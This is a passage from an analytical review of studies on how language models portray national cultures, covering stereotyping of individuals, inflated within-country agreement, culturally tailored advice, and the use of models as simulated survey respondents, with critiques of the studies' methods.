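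The conversations also contained information that the profiles lacked. In the published example, a 57-year-old man mentions that he works in Serbia, but his profile lists only "Europe". The comparison therefore changes the form of the information and, in at least some cases, its content.

GPT-5.1's rate fell from 85% after one exchange to 81% after three and 24% after five, even though the first exchange contained most of the demographic details. DeepSeek-V3's rate fell more gradually, and Qwen2.5 72B's hardly changed. Zhong and colleagues think the accumulated personal context gradually outweighed the stereotype, but the models may instead have become worse at using the profile as the text grew longer.

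They then used 80 real conversations from PRISM, a collection of people's chats with language models. Three of the four models tested on them moved further from the group's centre by a statistically significant amount. The fourth, Llama 3.1 70B, did not clearly do so. These conversations could contain real clues to what someone values, but the test measured only distance from the group's centre, so it does not show whether the models used those clues to get closer to the person.

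In one small experiment, Zhong and colleagues did give a model real information about people's values. They added statements to each profile based on the respondent's actual answers, such as that the person "strongly values family". GPT-5.1's rate rose from 81.4% to 93.3%. They interpret this as more stereotyping, because values are related to demographic groups. But the rate could also rise if the model's forecasts improved but stayed cautious, since people's real answers contain quirks that a few statements cannot predict. Reporting accuracy alongside the rate would help distinguish these explanations.

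None of these tests covers the structure error. If a model has learned about Greece from descriptions of Greek culture, it may portray a Greek clerk as stressed, strict about rules and attached to her employer all at once. Hofstede's own data suggest that these traits are almost uncorrelated among individuals. A researcher could have a model answer a question about each trait as several hundred different Greeks, then correlate the answers. Correlations near 0.5 would mean that the model had applied a pattern among countries to individuals.

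### Agreement within a country

A model could also make a country's people seem to agree more than they do. *Carefully Considering Culture*, from August 2026, examined this with cultural consensus theory, a method anthropologists use to find out what a group agrees on when there is no answer key. The method correlates each respondent's answers with everyone else's and calculates how much of the pattern a single shared set of answers could explain. A higher share means stronger agreement.

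The study compared WVS respondents in ten countries with the models' 60 sets of answers. Five of the countries were ethnically diverse (Colombia, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru and the United States) and five were not (Armenia, Germany, Greece, Japan and the Netherlands). In the diverse countries, the models agreed with one another more than the citizens did on 10 of the 12 subjects covered. In the less diverse countries they did so on 8. The study also measured how often the models' shared answer was the same as the citizens':

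| Subject | Same answer, diverse countries | Same answer, less diverse countries | Extra agreement among models, diverse countries | Extra agreement among models, less diverse countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 100% | 80% | +0.17 | +0.18 |
| Corruption | 80% | 88% | +0.23 | +0.12 |
| Science and technology | 36% | 48% | +0.20 | +0.15 |
| Ethical values | 34% | 50% | −0.10 | −0.22 |
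| Happiness and well-being | 44% | 36% | −0.03 | −0.31 |

The extra agreement on religion and corruption is weak evidence that the models artificially inflated a real consensus, which is how the study describes it. If each prompt led a model to describe a typical citizen, the answers were 60 estimates of the same thing and should agree more than 60 citizens would. Running the models at temperature 0 probably increased the agreement further. High agreement between Llama and Qwen about what Peruvians think does not mean that either model would describe Peruvians as unanimous.

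The results for science and technology are more worrying because the models agreed with one another more than citizens did, but their shared answer usually differed from the citizens'. A researcher who took agreement between several models as a sign of accuracy would have been misled. On ethical values and happiness, the models agreed with one another less than citizens did, so models do not always overstate agreement.

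A more direct test would be to ask a model what share of a country's people would choose each answer, as Daryani and colleagues did, and check how much disagreement it predicts. If a model predicted that 90% of Peruvians would choose an answer that only 60% chose in the survey, it would have overstated their agreement.

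## Use of model profiles in advice and research

When a chatbot adjusts its advice to a user's nationality, it uses facts about a country to predict something about a person. Researchers who use a model in place of survey respondents often need only an estimate for a country or a difference between countries. A model could therefore be good enough for some research but a poor basis for advice.

### Ten dilemmas in ten countries

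*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, April 2026) audited Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash using ten personal dilemmas. In one, a woman's husband and both their families want her to give up her career. In another, a family has chosen someone for the user to marry, but the user feels no emotional connection. For nine countries, the models received each dilemma in the local language alone, in the local language with a sentence such as "I am from India", and in English with that sentence. For the United States, they received it only in English, with no country named.

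Two other models rated the 840 answers from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). Jeripity Venkata then subtracted from the ratings a value based on the country's average answer to a WVS question. By this measure, the advice was too individualist by 0.76 points on average, 1.85 for Nigeria and 0.82 for India. It was too collectivist only for Japan, by 0.43.

These figures are unreliable because the audit compared the advice with the wrong survey questions. It used five WVS questions, and four of its labels do not match the World Values Survey's own questionnaire for 2017–2021:

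| Question | Label in the audit | Actual subject |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | Obedience | Whether men make better business executives than women |
| 45 | Divorce | Whether greater respect for authority would be good |
| 71 | Authority | Confidence in the government |
| 75 | Gender roles | Confidence in universities |

If the audit used the data with these question numbers, it judged advice about a woman's career against confidence in universities among people in her country. The country values suggest that it did. China is at the collectivist extreme on question 71 and Mexico is at the individualist extreme, which fits confidence in the government better than deference to authority.

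The scale is also a problem. Several country values are exactly 1.00 or 5.00, which Jeripity Venkata explains as averages at the end of a question's answer scale. An average could fall there only if every respondent in the country gave the same extreme answer. More likely, the rescaling put the most extreme countries at 1 and 5. A country value of 1 would then mean "lowest of the countries", while a rating of 1 means "strongly collectivist advice", so subtracting one from the other tells us little. Japan's value was 5.00 for four of the ten dilemmas, so no advice on those four could have counted as too individualist.

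The ratings are more informative before the subtraction. They averaged 4.23 for the United States, 3.04 for India and between 3.65 and 4.22 for the other eight countries, so the judges saw most of the advice as leaning towards individualism. When the language stayed the same, naming the country lowered the rating by 0.20 on average. The largest fall was 0.53, for Mexico, while the ratings for Brazil and Germany rose slightly. The models therefore adjust their advice to a stated nationality, usually towards collectivism.

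Comparisons between countries are less reliable, because the judges' instructions named the user's country, which could have influenced their ratings of the same advice. A third of the Nigerian answers also came from English prompts that did not mention Nigeria and were identical to the American ones, so the models could not adapt to a Nigerian user.

### Treating the average as the right answer

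Better survey questions would not have shown whether the advice was good. Jeripity Venkata calls the gap "misalignment" and writes that models push "in the wrong direction" in collectivist societies. This treats a country's average as the right answer for each user there. In one dilemma, a user with severe anxiety wants to follow a doctor's recommendation to see a therapist, but the family objects. Nigeria's value for this dilemma was 1.09, so advice would have matched it only by siding almost entirely with the family.

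That user has already written "I genuinely need help", which is much better evidence of what they want than their nationality. In Hofstede's data, nationality explained only about 4% of the variance in answers. Jeripity Venkata acknowledges that the audit measured how models behave, not what users from these countries want.

Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Do LLMs Represent Values Across Cultures?*, used Hofstede's dimensions in a similar way. They prepared 50 dilemmas for each dimension except indulgence, and each dilemma required a choice between two options. Five models answered either in the languages of 36 countries or in English with an instruction to imagine being "proudly and thoroughly" from one of them. The researchers then correlated the share of answers at one end of a dimension with the countries' scores. These are the results for the English country prompts:

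| Model | Individualism | Masculinity | Uncertainty avoidance | Long-term orientation | Power distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.39 | −0.03 | −0.49 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.27 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Command R+ | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.08 | −0.11 |
| Llama 3 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.35 | −0.01 | 0.14 |
| Gemma | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.06 | −0.24 |

With 36 countries, a correlation has to be above about 0.33 to differ reliably from zero. Three models have correlations above that level for individualism, and three do for uncertainty avoidance. The study marks even some correlations near 0.03 as significant, presumably because it treated each answer, rather than each country, as a separate observation. The negative correlations for power distance could mean that the models reversed the order of the countries, or that the researchers counted the answers at the low end of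 the scale. On long-term orientation, more than 80% of answers favoured the long-term option across all the languages and methods.

The assessment of Japan again depends on which scores are used. Command R+ gave individualist advice 72.4% of the time as an American and 19.6% as a Japanese person. Kharchenko and colleagues counted this as an error because The Culture Factor's revised scores put Japan slightly above the United States on individualism. The answers would have looked about right under Hofstede's original scores.

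The revised scores are probably more accurate. The University of Sussex's *New Global Study debunks East vs West Cultural Stereotypes* reports that Hofstede's scores were 27 points too individualist for English-speaking Western countries and 22 points too collectivist for East Asian ones. Together, these errors slightly exceed the 45-point gap between his American and Japanese scores. But even a correct score for Japan would not show what a particular Japanese user values.

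Kharchenko and colleagues recommend that models consult verified Hofstede scores when they make cultural assumptions, so that their advice rests on facts. This would build the ecological fallacy into the models' advice, because they would apply national averages to individual users. In one of their dilemmas, a medicine protects a user's vulnerable family from infection but gives the user constant nausea and migraines, and taking it counts as the collectivist choice. A model that followed the scores would be more likely to tell an Indonesian user (individualism 5) to take it than a Dutch one (individualism 100), even if both described the same symptoms.

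They recognise that their work could encourage overgeneralisation, and suggest that models should explain their cultural reasoning so that users can reject the advice. An explanation would help users who disagree, but it wouldn't make the score relevant to them. The Culture Factor, which supplied the scores, warns in *Why We Support Research?* that applying national scores to individuals is an ecological fallacy.

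Country averages can reasonably be used in advice to predict how other people will react. Someone considering divorce may want to know how neighbours or employers are likely to view it. Kharchenko and colleagues mention community disapproval as one possible consequence of culturally inappropriate advice, and a survey could help a model estimate that risk. The estimate requires only an inference about what is common in a country, and the user can then decide how much the disapproval matters.

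### Models in place of survey respondents

Researchers also use models as substitute respondents, a practice called silicon sampling. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) cites a review in which silicon sampling accounted for 34% of papers on language models and surveys. Its main attraction is lower cost. Cao, Liu and colleagues note in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* that large surveys are slow and expensive, so accurate simulations of their results would be valuable.

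The case for using language models is strongest in pilot studies. A researcher might use a model to find ambiguous questions or try out an analysis before paying for interviews. The researcher doesn't have to infer anything about a nation from the model, because real respondents will supply the results. The pilot can still mislead if people misunderstand a question that the model handles easily.

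Estimating a country's opinions requires an inference about the nation. *Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante and Verelst, 2025) compared simulated answers with a probability survey of Chileans. Accuracy on questions about trust was above 90% but varied substantially from question to question. An accuracy of 90% is less impressive when most Chileans agree, because if nine in ten people distrust an institution, a model can reach that accuracy by answering "distrust" every time.

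*Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) compared real and simulated country averages for the 27 EU member states on three outcomes. The correlations ranged from 0.60 to 0.73 for Gemini, 0.63 to 0.70 for Claude, and 0.19 to 0.48 for GPT. If the averages are roughly normally distributed, the simulated averages would put about 24% of country pairs in the wrong order at the highest correlation and about 44% at the lowest.

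On one outcome, Claude's answers were too low overall but still correlated at 0.65 with the real country averages. Hofstede's defence was meant for cases like this. That correlation leaves many errors about particular countries, so a researcher could use the simulated data to look for broad regional patterns but not to decide whether Austria or Slovenia scores higher.

### Predicting people and groups

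Results are worse when researchers need to predict individuals. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) asked four models to predict how real WVS respondents from 63 countries answered value questions, given each person's country, age, sex, education and urban or rural home. They compared the models with a simple lookup, which gave the most common answer among other respondents with similar characteristics.

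The lookup was right 39% of the time, and the models were right 17% to 25% of the time. Counting only exact matches makes the models look worse than they were, because many of the questions had ten-point scales. Three of the four models were off by an average of 1.83 to 1.86 points, still no better than the lookup, which was off by 1.74 and needs no language model.

When Chen and colleagues asked models for the probability of each answer instead of a single prediction, the better models came close to the overall distribution of human answers. But that comparison pooled people from all 63 countries, and with only about 90 simulated respondents per question, the study couldn't show whether the models matched the answers from any one country.

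They also tested whether models could find the group with the most extreme opinion, a common commercial use. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the wrong group in 72% of the WVS comparisons, and its typical gap between groups was 2.5 times the real one. Some of this could be chance, because the human figures came from nearly 92,000 respondents and the models' from far fewer. If four groups of 23 people all had a true rate of 50%, the highest and lowest would typically differ by about 21 points. But chance cannot explain the largest errors. On whether the government or individuals should be responsible for people's welfare, education groups differed by less than 5 points in the survey and by 74 in the model's answers.

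*How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith 2026), a Pew Research Center study, also found that simulated respondents exaggerate differences between groups and make some answers look nearly universal. But in *AI as Respondent* (2026), which covered views of the ideal family, models understated the differences and missed a gendered pattern in people's answers. Researchers cannot fix both problems with one correction. The models may exaggerate differences when a familiar stereotype exists, such as a political one, and miss differences that people write about less.

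### Countries that are hard to survey

Simulated respondents would be most useful where war, censorship or cost prevents a proper survey. In those cases, a model that is worse than a survey could still be better than having no data. Chen and colleagues' lookup needs the missing data, so it is not a fair comparison there.

Cao and colleagues offer some support for this use. They trained models further on country-level survey results, and *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) reports that this brought predictions closer to the real answers, even for countries and questions left out of the training. Chen and colleagues, however, write that the same method still struggles to generalise.

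It is right to test predictions on countries that were left out, but the predictions can be checked only if those countries have been surveyed. Countries without surveys probably differ in other ways too, such as how freely people can write online. A researcher could reasonably use a simulation to plan fieldwork in such a country, but would have little basis for publishing the results as an estimate of what people there think.

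*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), which tries to improve these simulations, says they should not replace public consultation or participatory research. Even if a government could forecast citizens' answers correctly, skipping the consultation would deny them a chance to influence its decision, including by raising issues that officials had not thought to ask about.

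### Observed and predicted harms

Most of the harms these studies describe are predictions. Jeripity Venkata warns that similar advice everywhere could make cultures more alike, but tested the models on invented dilemmas and did not follow any users. Kharchenko and colleagues did not observe anyone facing the community disapproval they describe. Chen and colleagues calculated which groups a marketing team would wrongly target, but did not study a team that had done so.

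Researchers have observed language models producing national stereotypes. In Kharchenko and colleagues' test, Llama 3 used the word "comrade" in most of its answers as a Russian and made up an Armenian proverb. Command R+ advised a user to abandon "weak American social media platforms" and drink vodka with friends. The instruction to be "proudly and thoroughly" Russian probably encouraged this, so ordinary users may see it less often. Such replies could offend or mislead people, but the study did not measure users' reactions.

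Invented survey data have already deceived the public in at least one case. *Synthetic everything is warping America* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that a polling firm admitted in August 2026 that it had faked results in two prominent American races, then called the operation a "short-term social experiment" on misinformation. More accurate simulations would not have prevented the deception, because the firm had not misjudged how well a model could represent voters.
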